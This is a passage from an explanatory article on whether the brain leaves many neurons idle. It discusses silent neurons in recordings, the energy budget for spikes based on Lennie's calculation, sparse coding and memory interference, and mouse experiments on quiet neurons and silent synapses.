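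These objections show that the claim is unproven, but they don't show that every neuron fires. Permanently silent neurons are possible in principle. In *Balanced Active Core in Heterogeneous Neuronal Networks*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2019) found that simulated networks with very uneven wiring split into an active core and a group that produced no spikes. For the same amount of excitation, neurons in the silent group received more than twice as much inhibition. But the simulated wiring was fixed, whereas a living brain changes its connections as it learns.

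Some evidence also suggests that silent cells are in working order. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* describes 17 neurons that researchers observed in living mice, then found again and tested in slices of brain tissue. Active and inactive cells had similar electrical properties, but the synapses that excite a cell were larger in place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. If silent cells are quiet because their inputs are weaker, stronger inputs might make them fire. Other researchers have tried activating silent neurons directly.

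### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey covers almost the whole mouse brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) combined recordings from 12 laboratories, which had inserted 699 Neuropixels probes into 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The probes sampled 279 brain areas, and almost everywhere the researchers found activity related to the movement the mouse was about to make. This is strong evidence against idle regions, at least in mice.

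The paper is much weaker evidence about idle cells. Its headline figure is 621,733 neurons, but this includes signals that mix the spikes of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 12 percent. The other 88 percent are not silent neurons, because a cell had to fire to appear in the data.

Larger recordings alone do not solve this problem. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded through 3,072 channels at once across more than 20 regions of the mouse brain. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* analysed recordings of up to about 3,000 neurons at a time, but excluded any that fired less than once every 100 seconds. That exclusion may have suited the study's purpose, but it removes the neurons that the dark-matter dispute is about.

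Voltage imaging is more promising because its indicator responds to a neuron's voltage instead of its calcium, so it can show single spikes and silent cells in the same film. In *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*, researchers filmed 182 neurons in the visual cortex of an awake mouse, taking a frame every 1.25 milliseconds. The main limitation is the short recording time. The example trial lasted about eight seconds, and under the random-firing model, a neuron averaging 0.1 spikes per second would have a 44 percent chance of staying silent throughout.

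Human recordings are much scarcer, because surgeons put electrodes into people's brains only for medical reasons. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* reports Neuropixels recordings made during awake epilepsy surgery, in tissue that the surgeons were about to remove. The 19 patients in *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations* also had epilepsy, and their doctors placed the electrodes where they hoped to find the source of the seizures. Neither group is a fair sample of healthy human brains.

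Human data can also leave out quiet tissue. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* reused Neuropixels recordings from earlier patients but excluded one patient because the recording contained very little spiking. This made sense for a study of electrode spacing, but a survey of silent neurons would have especially needed that patient's data.

The human recordings offer some evidence that neurons take turns. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people who were doing a memory task with pictures. Information about the type of picture was spread across many neurons, but each contributed only at particular times. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding only for items that people later remembered, and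 only in neurons whose firing had risen when the item first appeared. Both studies cover only neurons that electrodes had detected, an average of about 30 per person in the picture study.

Nobody has measured what share of a person's neurons stays silent for a day, let alone a lifetime. The cell-attached percentages come from small patches of rodent cortex, and about four in five human neurons are in the cerebellum. Estimates of how many human neurons can be active at once are usually based on the brain's energy supply.

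## Why can the brain not run all its neurons at once?

If every neuron in the human cortex fired rapidly at once, they would need far more power than the body can supply. The whole brain runs on about 17 watts (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, *The metabolic costs of cognition*, 2025). The cortex alone would need about 300 watts if all its neurons fired 50 times per second, based on the energy figures in Peter Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). That is more than three times what the entire body uses at rest. The limit applies to the total number of spikes, so the brain can still use every neuron as long as they don't all fire rapidly together.

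### What a spike costs

A resting neuron contains few sodium ions and many potassium ions (ions are charged atoms). During a spike, sodium rushes in and potassium flows out. Pumps in the cell's membrane then move the ions back, breaking down one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions they push out.

The spike also makes other cells use energy. When it reaches a synapse, calcium enters the end of the sending fibre and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate in the cortex. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, letting in sodium that the neuron must then pump out. Glial cells take up the used glutamate and neurons repackage it, which also takes ATP. Lennie estimated that the average human cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses, so one spike can cause ion flows in thousands of places.

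Silent neurons use energy too. Ions constantly leak through their membranes, so the pumps must keep working to hold each cell at its resting voltage, ready to fire.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin broke down the energy used for signalling in the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They estimated that spikes use 47 percent of this energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34 percent, maintaining resting voltages 13 percent, and recycling glutamate 3 percent.

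They also predicted that no more than 15 percent of neurons would be active at the same time, because spreading information over a modest share of the neurons saves energy and gets more computing power from a fixed number of cells. By this reasoning, a brain with 20 percent of its neurons active would be less efficient, but it would not necessarily run out of energy.

### Lennie's calculation

Lennie asked how much firing the human cortex's energy supply can support. He started from Attwell and Laughlin's costs for a rat neuron and scaled them up, because human cortical neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. He then compared the cost of a spike with the energy available for spikes:

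1. A gram of human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP. Lennie took the cortex to weigh 475 grams, so it uses 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
2. Blocking the ion pumps with a drug cuts energy use by about half. The pumps therefore use about 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules per minute.
3. Holding all the neurons and glial cells at their resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of these. After rounding, 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute are left for spikes.
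4. Pumping the ions back after one spike, including those that enter the receiving neurons, takes 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules.
5. The cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

Dividing the energy left for spikes by the cost of a spike, the number of neurons and the 60 seconds in a minute gives the average firing rate:

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

That is about one spike every six seconds. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a check of the calculation, notes that Lennie elsewhere puts the energy for a spike at 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules, and treats the mismatch as a small error. It probably isn't an error, because the higher figure includes releasing and recycling transmitter, while the energy in step 3 is only for pumping ions. The lower figure is therefore the right one to use.

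How many neurons can be active at once depends on what counts as active. Lennie chose 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, because neurons in monkeys doing demanding tasks can briefly reach rates as high as 100 per second. Dividing the average rate of 0.16 spikes per second by 50 gives 1 neuron in 312, or about 60 million across the cortex. Even that many can be active only if all the others are silent. The familiar figure of one percent comes from Lennie's summary, where he wrote that the share of active neurons is limited "possibly to fewer than 1%". His best estimate is about a third of that.

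The fraction of neurons that can be active at once is much larger if a lower firing rate counts as active. The same energy would support 1 neuron in 31 firing at 5 spikes per second, or every neuron firing at 0.16 spikes per second. If neurons fired at random at that lower rate, nearly all of them would fire at least once within a minute, so Lennie's result is compatible with a cortex in which no neuron is idle for long.

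The brain's energy supply limits how much of the cortex can work hard at once. Lennie calculated that less than a tenth of the cortex could be busy if 3 percent of the neurons in each busy area were firing at 50 spikes per second. He suggested that this is one reason the brain needs attention, which directs the limited energy to the areas a task requires, and why it controls blood flow locally.

Lennie made a separate estimate for the visual cortex, where glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering pattern. If the neurons were silent in the dark, the extra energy would support an average of 0.80 spikes per second, equivalent to 1 neuron in 63 firing at 50 spikes per second. But the neurons may already have been firing, since a sample of 230 in lightly anaesthetised macaques averaged 3 spikes per second while the animals viewed a uniform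 field. From that rate, the extra energy would support 2 more spikes per second, equivalent to 1 neuron in 25 firing at 50. Lennie thought 1 in 63 more likely, because electrodes tend to record from the more active cells. He also doubted that any other part of the cortex had a larger share of its neurons active at once, since sensory areas seem to use the most energy.

### What more spikes would cost

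The cortex's energy use has a fixed part and a part that grows with firing. With Lennie's figures, and with r as the average number of spikes per second per neuron, the total is roughly

0.87 + 0.80r

times its normal value. At the normal rate of 0.16, the two parts add up to 1.

| Average spikes per second | Cortex's energy use, compared with normal | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | Normal use |
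| 1.6 | Just over 2 times | |
| 1.8 | 2.3 times | Normal use of the whole brain |
| 13 | 11 times | Normal use of the whole body |
| 50 | About 40 times | |
| 100 | About 80 times | |

As the second row of this table shows, ten times as many spikes would take only a little over twice the cortex's present energy, because most of that energy goes to processes that don't depend on firing. People usually overlook this row and quote the lower ones as proof that the brain cannot supply the energy for more activity.

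The tenfold increase would add 8 or 9 watts, or about 180 kilocalories a day, to the needs of a brain that normally uses 17 watts. Many people could easily eat that much more, but delivering the energy would be harder because the brain stores very little and depends on a continuous supply from the blood. Strong visual stimulation raises glucose use in the visual cortex by about half, but nobody has shown that blood vessels could sustain a doubled supply to the entire cortex.

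This matters for the first premise of the energy-limit version of the argument. The brain clearly lacks the power to run more than a small share of its neurons at 50 spikes per second. But the body could probably fuel much more firing than Lennie estimated, so the present rate looks more like a trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of firing than a physical maximum.

Some of the energy a neuron uses whether or not it fires goes to maintenance. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much the tissue's oxygen use fell. Replacing the two protein scaffolds that give cells their shape accounted for 25 percent and 22 percent of the oxygen use, and making fats for another 18 percent. Making proteins accounted for surprisingly little. The shares may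 differ in an intact adult brain, but a neuron needs a good deal of energy even if it never fires.

### How far could the estimate be wrong?

Lennie obtained the energy available for spikes by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so a modest error in either can change the answer a great deal. His supplement shows what happens when single assumptions change:

| Assumption | Lennie's value | Alternative | Resulting spikes per second |
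|---|---|---|---|
| Share of energy used by ion pumps | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| | | 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use, in micromoles per gram per minute | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Share of synaptic transmissions that fail | 50% | 20% | 0.12 |
| | | 80% | 0.24 |
| Neurons per cubic millimetre | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.23 |

One source of uncertainty can cut Lennie's estimate to an eighth and another can triple it, so his claim that no single source would have a large effect is hard to accept. When he changed five assumptions together to allow more firing, he got an average of 0.94 spikes per second. Even at that rate, only about 1 neuron in 53 could fire at 50 spikes per second.

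The estimate of how much energy a spike uses has fallen since then. Attwell and Laughlin had calculated the minimum amount of sodium that must enter a neuron to produce a spike, then multiplied it by four. The multiplier came from the squid's giant nerve fibre, where sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, so the two currents partly cancel and extra sodium has to enter. Later experiments found much less overlap in mammals, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the four with 1.24. In the new estimate, the share of the cortex's signalling energy used by spikes fell from 47 to 21 percent, and the share used by the receiving side of synapses rose from 34 to 50 percent.

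*Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* calculates that, in rats, spikes that use less energy raise the average rate the same energy supports from 4 to 6.8 spikes per second. Hromádka and colleagues' direct recordings from rat auditory cortex had a mean of 4.9, which is between the two.

Lennie's estimate changes less, because synapses already made up more than half of the energy he counted per spike. Using 1.24 instead of four lowers the energy for pumping from 2.2 to about 1.5 billion ATP molecules and raises the firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22. Even that increase may be too large. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, agrees that earlier budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes but adds that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the tiny packages that hold transmitter.

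A spike also uses less energy when synapses are unreliable, because a failed transmission causes no ion flow in the receiving cell. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a spike releases transmitter at a synapse a quarter of the time, and Lennie assumed half. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, describes release in the human cortex as highly probable. If so, each spike uses more energy than Lennie estimated, and the cortex can produce fewer spikes.

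The largest disagreement is over how much energy is available for spikes. Lennie calculates that about an eighth of the cortex's energy is available for them. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that signalling uses about 70 percent of the energy in grey matter, even without counting resting voltages. Putting 70 percent into Lennie's calculation and keeping his other figures gives about 0.9 spikes per second. Also assuming that each spike uses less energy gives about 1.2. AI Impacts attributes such differences to scaling from rodent neurons to human ones, and has little confidence in that scaling. But it notes that giving nearly all the cortex's energy to signalling would raise Lennie's figure by a factor of only about eight, so an average much above one spike per second is unlikely.

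A quicker calculation gives the same result. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the brain uses 10 watts for spikes, that it has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and that a spike uses 10⁻¹⁴ joules at each synapse it reaches. One spike from every neuron would then take 10 joules, so 10 watts is enough for each neuron to spike once per second. The agreement is partly luck, because every figure is rounded to a power of ten. With a more plausible 300 trillion synapses instead of a quadrillion, the same calculation would give more than 3 spikes per second.

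Zhou and colleagues' figure is also an average for the whole brain, and the cerebellum's granule cells use energy differently. In Howarth and colleagues' model of the rat cerebellum, a granule cell uses 71 percent of its signalling energy to maintain its resting voltage and only 10 percent on spikes. Doubling the granule cells' firing rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second raised the signalling energy of the cerebellar cortex by 17 percent. This is another reason not to apply Lennie's limit to the whole brain.

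It isn't certain that human neurons fire less than those of rats. Lennie estimated that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, although a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose, and he concluded that far fewer human neurons are active. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If a human neuron gets about as much glucose as a rat's but needs several times more energy for each spike, it must fire less often, though the difference is smaller if Lennie's scaling overestimates the energy per spike.

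Direct recordings could settle this, but those from humans mostly miss neurons that rarely fire. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives 4 spikes per second as the average for "our neurons", the same rate used in the rodent energy budgets. By Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike, a human cortex firing at that rate would use nearly twice as much energy as the whole brain does. Either the human average is well below 4 spikes per second or his estimate is much too high.

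Researchers also divide the brain's energy use by purpose. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) separated the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results over long distances, and found that communication took more than 20 times as much. In a 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they lowered their estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. The ratio depends on how they define and measure computation, but in both versions, most of the energy needed to have more neurons active goes to carrying their signals to other neurons.

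### The energy cost of mental effort

Jamadar and colleagues agree with Raichle that a difficult task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 percent. The increase should be much larger if thinking hard meant switching on a large idle reserve. Raichle's *The restless brain* describes how Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues noticed more than fifty years earlier how little energy a task adds.

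Five percent of 17 watts is less than one watt, so eight hours of concentrated work would use only about six extra kilocalories, roughly the energy in a third of a teaspoon of sugar.

The increase is small partly because the resting brain is busy. It regulates the body and consolidates memories, and people lying idle in a scanner still plan, remember and worry. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told Quanta Magazine that most of the background energy may be used to predict what the body will need next, although this is speculation. A whole-brain average also does not show local changes. Energy use rises in the areas a task engages and falls somewhat in the default mode network, a set of regions that is more active when people let their minds wander.

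Tiredness after a day of mental work does not mean the brain has run out of fuel. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment*, a 2026 review, describes a demanding task as adding work for the local energy supply, without any prior shortage of ATP. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, offered Quanta an evolutionary explanation for fatigue: our ancestors often went short of food, and fatigue stopped them from burning energy they might need later. If the brain used 5 percent more energy for 20 days, the extra would equal a full day's normal supply.

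A small rise in energy use can accompany a large rise in firing. If Lennie is right that most of the cortex's energy goes to upkeep that continues whether or not neurons fire, 5 percent more energy would support nearly 40 percent more spikes, but if signalling uses 70 percent of the energy, it would support only about 7 percent more. Glucose measurements alone therefore cannot show how many additional neurons a hard problem recruits.

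## Are silent neurons wasted capacity?

Silent neurons are mostly not wasted capacity. A pattern of activity carries information only because some neurons are silent while others fire. If all of them fired constantly, the brain could represent just one thing. This seriously weakens the spare-capacity version of the argument, which treats every quiet neuron as one that could be adding to intelligence. But it does not show that the brain's present level of activity is the best possible, and on some measures a brain with more energy could carry more information. Experiments in rodents have also found quiet neurons that can influence an animal's choices, and synapses that have almost no effect until learning strengthens them.

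### How silence carries information

Suppose that each of N neurons is either active or silent during a short window, and that exactly k of them are active. The number of possible patterns is "N choose k":

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

where N! means all the whole numbers from 1 to N multiplied together. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the group's capacity in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number. For 100 neurons:

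| Active neurons | Possible patterns | Capacity in bits | Bits per active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 17 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 96 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of 100 neurons, having 90 active gives the same capacity as having ten active, because a list of the ten silent neurons identifies the pattern as well as a list of ten active ones. But 90 active neurons use far more energy. If all 100 are active, only one pattern is possible, so the group carries no information.

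A sparse code already gives each neuron a part in some patterns. If the brain used all the patterns with ten active neurons equally often, each of the 100 neurons would be active a tenth of the time. Defining "using every neuron" this way, rather than as having them all fire together, therefore doesn't support the spare-capacity version.

For example, *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses* (Blättler and Hahnloser, 2011) describes a simulated network of 196 neurons trained on the songs that one bird produced in a day, using a rule that penalised firing. Two of the model neurons came to respond to the same syllable, one when it was sung at a higher pitch and the other at a lower pitch. Only one of the two responded strongly to any one rendition, so the other's silence was also a clue to the pitch. In real birds, some neurons in the song-control areas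 are silent for a whole song except for a single burst, which marks a particular moment in the song.

The capacities in the table are upper limits. Neurons could reach them only if they were perfectly reliable, every pattern were equally likely, and the rest of the brain could tell all the patterns apart.

### Why costly spikes favour sparse codes

In 1969 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow used the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to encode the same information with less and less firing. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996), Levy and Baxter found that the codes with the largest capacity are generally not the best when energy use is taken into account.

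Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2017), in *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities*, set out the calculation. In a large group where a share p of the neurons is active, the capacity per neuron in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest, at one bit, when half of the neurons are active. Now suppose that a resting neuron uses r units of energy and an active one uses one unit more. The capacity per unit of energy is

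H(p) / (p + r)

The most efficient share of active neurons depends on how much extra energy activity takes:

| Extra energy for an active neuron, compared with resting | Most efficient share active |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 38% |
| 10 times as much | 16% |
| 100 times as much | 3.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.5% |

When firing takes much more energy than resting, a few active neurons carry more information than many would for the same energy. If firing takes only slightly more energy, it makes sense to have many active neurons. At the levels of energy use that Yang and colleagues consider realistic, the most efficient firing rates are about 1 to 8 spikes per second.

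Lennie applied Levy and Baxter's result to the human cortex. He estimated that a neuron firing 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times the energy it needs to hold its resting voltage, and concluded that about 3 percent of neurons should be active. Using a similar model, he calculated that 1 to 4 percent should be active in a group of neurons that has to represent 100 to 1,000 different things.

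His ratio leaves out some of the cortex's fixed energy use, such as the energy needed to maintain cells and the resting voltages of glial cells. Including it, with the rest of his energy budget unchanged, lowers the ratio to about 46 and raises the most efficient share to about 6 percent, which is still far below half.

### Why sparse memories interfere less

Sparse codes may also make memories easier to keep apart. In a common theory, the brain stores a pattern by strengthening the synapses between neurons that are active together, so that part of the pattern can later bring back the rest. Two memories that share many neurons also share many synapses, so recalling one may bring back pieces of the other.

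A small model shows how much this matters. Take 100 neurons with a connection between every pair, 4,950 in all, each of which is either weak or strong. Storing a memory makes all the connections between its active neurons strong:

- **Ten active neurons per memory:** Each memory strengthens 45 connections, and two random memories share one neuron on average. After ten memories, about 9 percent of the connections are strong.
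- **Fifty active neurons per memory:** Each memory strengthens 1,225 connections, and two random memories share 25 neurons on average. After ten memories, about 94 percent of the connections are strong.

Once nearly all the connections are strong, their strengths carry little information about which neurons belong together. Suppose that during recall a silent neuron switches on if it has strong connections to every active neuron in the stored pattern. The network can then hold about 80 of the sparse memories, but only about six of the dense ones, before recall switches on an average of one wrong neuron. Each dense memory contains roughly twice as many bits, but the sparse memories hold about six times as much information in total.

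Real synapses have more than two strengths and can weaken as well as strengthen, which would help the dense code. Extreme sparseness also has drawbacks. If each memory had its own neuron, 100 neurons could hold only 100 memories, and the death of one cell would erase a memory.

### What happens when too many neurons fire together

During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire in abnormal synchrony. Active neurons excite others, which excite still more. Inhibition normally rises with excitation and keeps it from spreading, but in a seizure it fails to do so. A small seizure in the motor cortex may make a hand jerk, while one that involves much of both hemispheres usually causes loss of consciousness.

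In an extreme case, 100 neurons always fire together or stay silent together. The group then has only two possible patterns, so its capacity is one bit. This is true even if the neurons are active half of the time, which would give independent neurons their highest capacity.

Yang and colleagues studied less extreme synchrony in a simulated network with four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one. They increased synchrony by making excitation fade faster and inhibition fade more slowly. Information per unit of energy was highest at moderate synchrony, which removed redundant spikes without causing large joint bursts.

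Seizures are good evidence that more firing does not automatically mean better thinking, but they are weak evidence against raising activity in general, because a seizure also removes the differences in firing between neurons that a useful pattern needs. Many neurons may be silent at any given moment even during a seizure, so the brain is not running at 100 percent.

### Could a brain with more energy carry more information?

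The mathematics of sparse coding also supports the best objection to the argument above. A group of neurons can carry the most information at any moment when half of them are active, but in almost every measurement of the cortex, the active share is far lower. If limited energy is the reason, then sparse coding is a compromise, and a brain with more energy could carry more information by using more of its neurons at once.

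Lennie's own figures make this objection stronger. He estimated that the human cortex can have about 1 neuron in 312 strongly active, which gives a capacity of 0.031 bits per neuron in each window. The table compares this with two higher levels of activity, assuming that neurons are independent and reliable:

| Share strongly active | Capacity, compared with now | Cortex's energy use, compared with now |
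|---|---|---|
| 1 in 312 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 31 | 6.6 times | Just over 2 times |
| 1 in 2 | 32 times | About 21 times |

On these numbers, a cortex with ten times as much activity would carry more information per unit of energy and more in total, so efficiency alone cannot explain why the cortex is as quiet as Lennie estimated. His average may be too low, or the blood supply may be unable to support more firing. Lennie himself thinks a few busy areas run near the efficient level while the rest stay quiet.

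Experiments on single connections suggest that the brain does give up information to save energy. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, researchers used an electronic technique to imitate stronger or weaker synapses. With a stronger input, a neuron could transmit four times as much information as with its natural one. But in about 30 percent of cells, the strongest inputs shut down the channels that produce spikes, and firing fell again. The information transmitted also levelled off slightly below the 94 bits per second that the input contained.

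*Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* summarises such experiments at two successive connections in the visual pathway, from the optic nerve to the thalamus and from the thalamus to the visual cortex. At both, stronger synapses transmitted more information per second, but synapses of natural strength transmitted the most information per joule. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* suggests that the brain may favour energy efficiency "at the expense of computational power". That is close to the second premise of the energy-limit version of the argument. But these synapses mainly pass on signals from the eye, and losing less of those signals would not necessarily improve thinking.

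The best reply to the objection is that dense codes cause interference between memories. A dense code can represent more at one moment but may store much less over a lifetime, as the memory model shows. A brain that doubled what it could represent at one moment but lost most of its memories would probably be less intelligent.

Another reply is that other neurons have to read the code. Suppose a neuron should respond to one pattern and adds up the input from that pattern's active cells. If 10 of 100 neurons are active, the right pattern gives it 10 inputs and a random one gives it about 1. If 50 are active, the right pattern gives it 50 and a random one about 25. The sparse pattern is therefore easier to recognise when the receiving neuron's threshold is imprecise. With an exact threshold the advantage disappears, because the overlap between patterns also varies more by chance when more neurons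 are active. In both cases, the right pattern's input is about ten standard deviations above the random average.

Barta and Kostal (2019) note in *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* that Levy and Baxter's analysis assumes noiseless neurons. In their simulations, a neuron that received more inhibition for the same average firing rate responded more reliably, but over a narrower range of rates. The gain in information per unit of energy was almost negligible, and strong inhibition reduced it. Greater reliability is therefore a poor explanation for why so many neurons stay quiet.

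Patterns of activity with little overlap let the brain learn something new without disturbing what it already knows. Overlap is useful when a lesson should carry over, for example when a child scratched by one cat becomes careful around others. The best level of activity therefore depends on how much a brain needs to separate its experiences and how much it needs to generalise from them.

These replies make it very unlikely that a brain would work best with half or all of its neurons active, but they do not show that one or three percent is ideal. A brain with more energy might do better with somewhat more activity, particularly if its wiring had developed to use the extra activity. Some designers of artificial networks also keep most units inactive to save computation.

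### Stimulating quiet neurons in mice

If quiet neurons are a reserve, activating them should do something useful. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) tested this in the barrel cortex, the mouse's whisker area. They moved the whiskers on both sides of a mouse's face and trained the mouse to lick left or right to show which side had moved more.

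While the mice did this, the researchers filmed calcium signals in the upper layers of the cortex. About 14 percent of the cells responded selectively to touch on the opposite side of the face, and another 14 percent to touch on the same side. The remaining 72 percent showed no significant preference and, on average, no reliable response. Gauld and colleagues call these cells non-coding but say they might encode something the task did not test. Calcium imaging can also miss single spikes, so some of these cells may not have been completely silent.

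The mice's neurons carried a protein that makes cells fire in response to light. The researchers could therefore aim a laser at 30 chosen neurons at once, of which about 19 usually responded. They combined this with whisker movements that the mouse found hard to tell apart:

1. On average, stimulation made no difference. The mice reported the side opposite the recorded cortex on 56 percent of trials without it, and on 56 or 58 percent with it, depending on which group of neurons the laser activated.
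2. The more neurons the laser activated, the more the mice favoured the opposite side. The correlation was 0.3, so the number of neurons accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in bias.
3. The number of non-coding neurons activated predicted the bias. The number of touch-selective neurons did not, although the laser activated few of those.

These cells can therefore influence behaviour, at least when a laser forces them to fire. The paper's full title says that activating them can "enhance perception", but leaning towards one side is different from perceiving more accurately. On the difficult trials, the mice received a reward with a probability of 50 percent, so the bias did not earn them more water.

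Extra activity in the cortex can be misleading. In an earlier part of the study, when the researchers lit up a whole patch of barrel cortex brightly enough, some mice reported a whisker movement that had not happened.

Activating the quiet cells also reduced the activity of others. Whisker-responsive neurons that the laser had not targeted responded about 19 percent less on average during stimulation. Gauld and colleagues cite work in the visual cortex in which activating non-coding neurons impaired performance by suppressing the cells the animal needed for the task.

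The experiment also helps explain why the cells are quiet. The laser had much less effect on non-coding neurons when the whiskers moved at the same time, which means that touch was triggering inhibition that suppressed them. Neurons that responded strongly to touch on the opposite side were largely unaffected. This selective inhibition would make the useful signal stand out. Gauld and colleagues add that it may prevent excessive excitation, reduce redundancy and save energy. They suggest that the brain could release the quiet cells itself, either by inhibiting the inhibitory neurons or through learning. A mouse may therefore have a reserve of neurons that its brain can already use when needed.

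### Neurons that only seem unresponsive

Some neurons look idle because of how their activity is measured. Researchers usually count a neuron as unresponsive if a sound doesn't change its average firing rate, even though the timing of its spikes may have changed.

*Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (Insanally, Carcea and colleagues, 2019) looked for information in the timing of neurons' spikes. The researchers trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard one tone and to ignore six others. Of 177 neurons in the auditory cortex and a frontal area, 107 (60 percent) neither responded to the tones nor gradually changed their firing rate before the rat acted.

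The researchers then recorded the gaps between each neuron's spikes and estimated how likely each length of gap was after the target tone and after other tones. For every new trial, their program started by assuming a 50 percent chance that the rat had heard the target, then updated that probability after each gap. They did the same for the rat's choice.

Some of the seemingly unresponsive neurons did carry information:

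| | Information about the tone | Information about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Seemingly unresponsive neurons (107) | 28 (26%) | 32 (30%) |
| Responsive neurons (70) | 39 (56%) | 43 (61%) |

The program found no significant information of either kind in most of the unresponsive neurons. But it analysed each cell separately for this comparison, and small groups were often more informative. The activity of groups of neurons could predict when a rat was about to make a mistake, and the predictions improved when a larger share of the cells were seemingly unresponsive.

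An article from NYU Langone, where the team worked, called them "silent-type" neurons. In it, the senior investigator, Robert Froemke, said that if further experiments confirmed the findings, these neurons might be doing much of the brain's hard work. The label is misleading because the study analysed the gaps between a neuron's spikes, and a neuron that never fires has none. The study therefore provides no evidence about truly silent cells. It also does not prove that the rat's brain uses the information the program extracted.

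Later work by Insanally's group makes it more likely that the brain uses seemingly unresponsive neurons. In *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Toth, Sidleck and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,327 neurons in the auditory cortex of 14 mice. The mice learned to lick for water after one tone and not after another, and then the researchers swapped the tones. While the mice were improving fastest, both before and after the swap, the number of seemingly unresponsive neurons rose by about a quarter. Among the neurons that carried the most information about the tones, the number of seemingly unresponsive ones more than doubled.

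The researchers then used light to block signals to the auditory cortex from the secondary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements. Many seemingly unresponsive neurons began responding to the tones, and the mice had trouble learning the new rule. The blocked pathway may have other functions, so the change in those neurons may not have caused the difficulty. But the mice did worse when the neurons became more responsive by the usual measure, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those neurons were spare capacity.

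### Silent synapses

An active neuron can also have silent synapses, which are connections that do almost nothing. At an ordinary excitatory synapse, glutamate acts mainly through channels called AMPA receptors. A silent synapse has few or none of these. It has another kind of channel, the NMDA receptor, but magnesium ions block this while the neuron is at rest, so the synapse has little effect unless something else has already raised the neuron's voltage.

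Neuroscientists knew that silent synapses were common in young brains but thought they were scarce in adults. Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022), in *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, looked for them in the visual cortex of adult mice. They enlarged the preserved tissue to see finer detail under a microscope, and examined 2,234 of the tiny protrusions on which neurons receive signals. About 30 percent were filopodia, which are thin and lack a distinct head. That was roughly ten times the share earlier studies had reported. Most of the filopodia touched a sending fibre but had no detectable AMPA receptors. About a quarter of all the synapses appeared to be silent.

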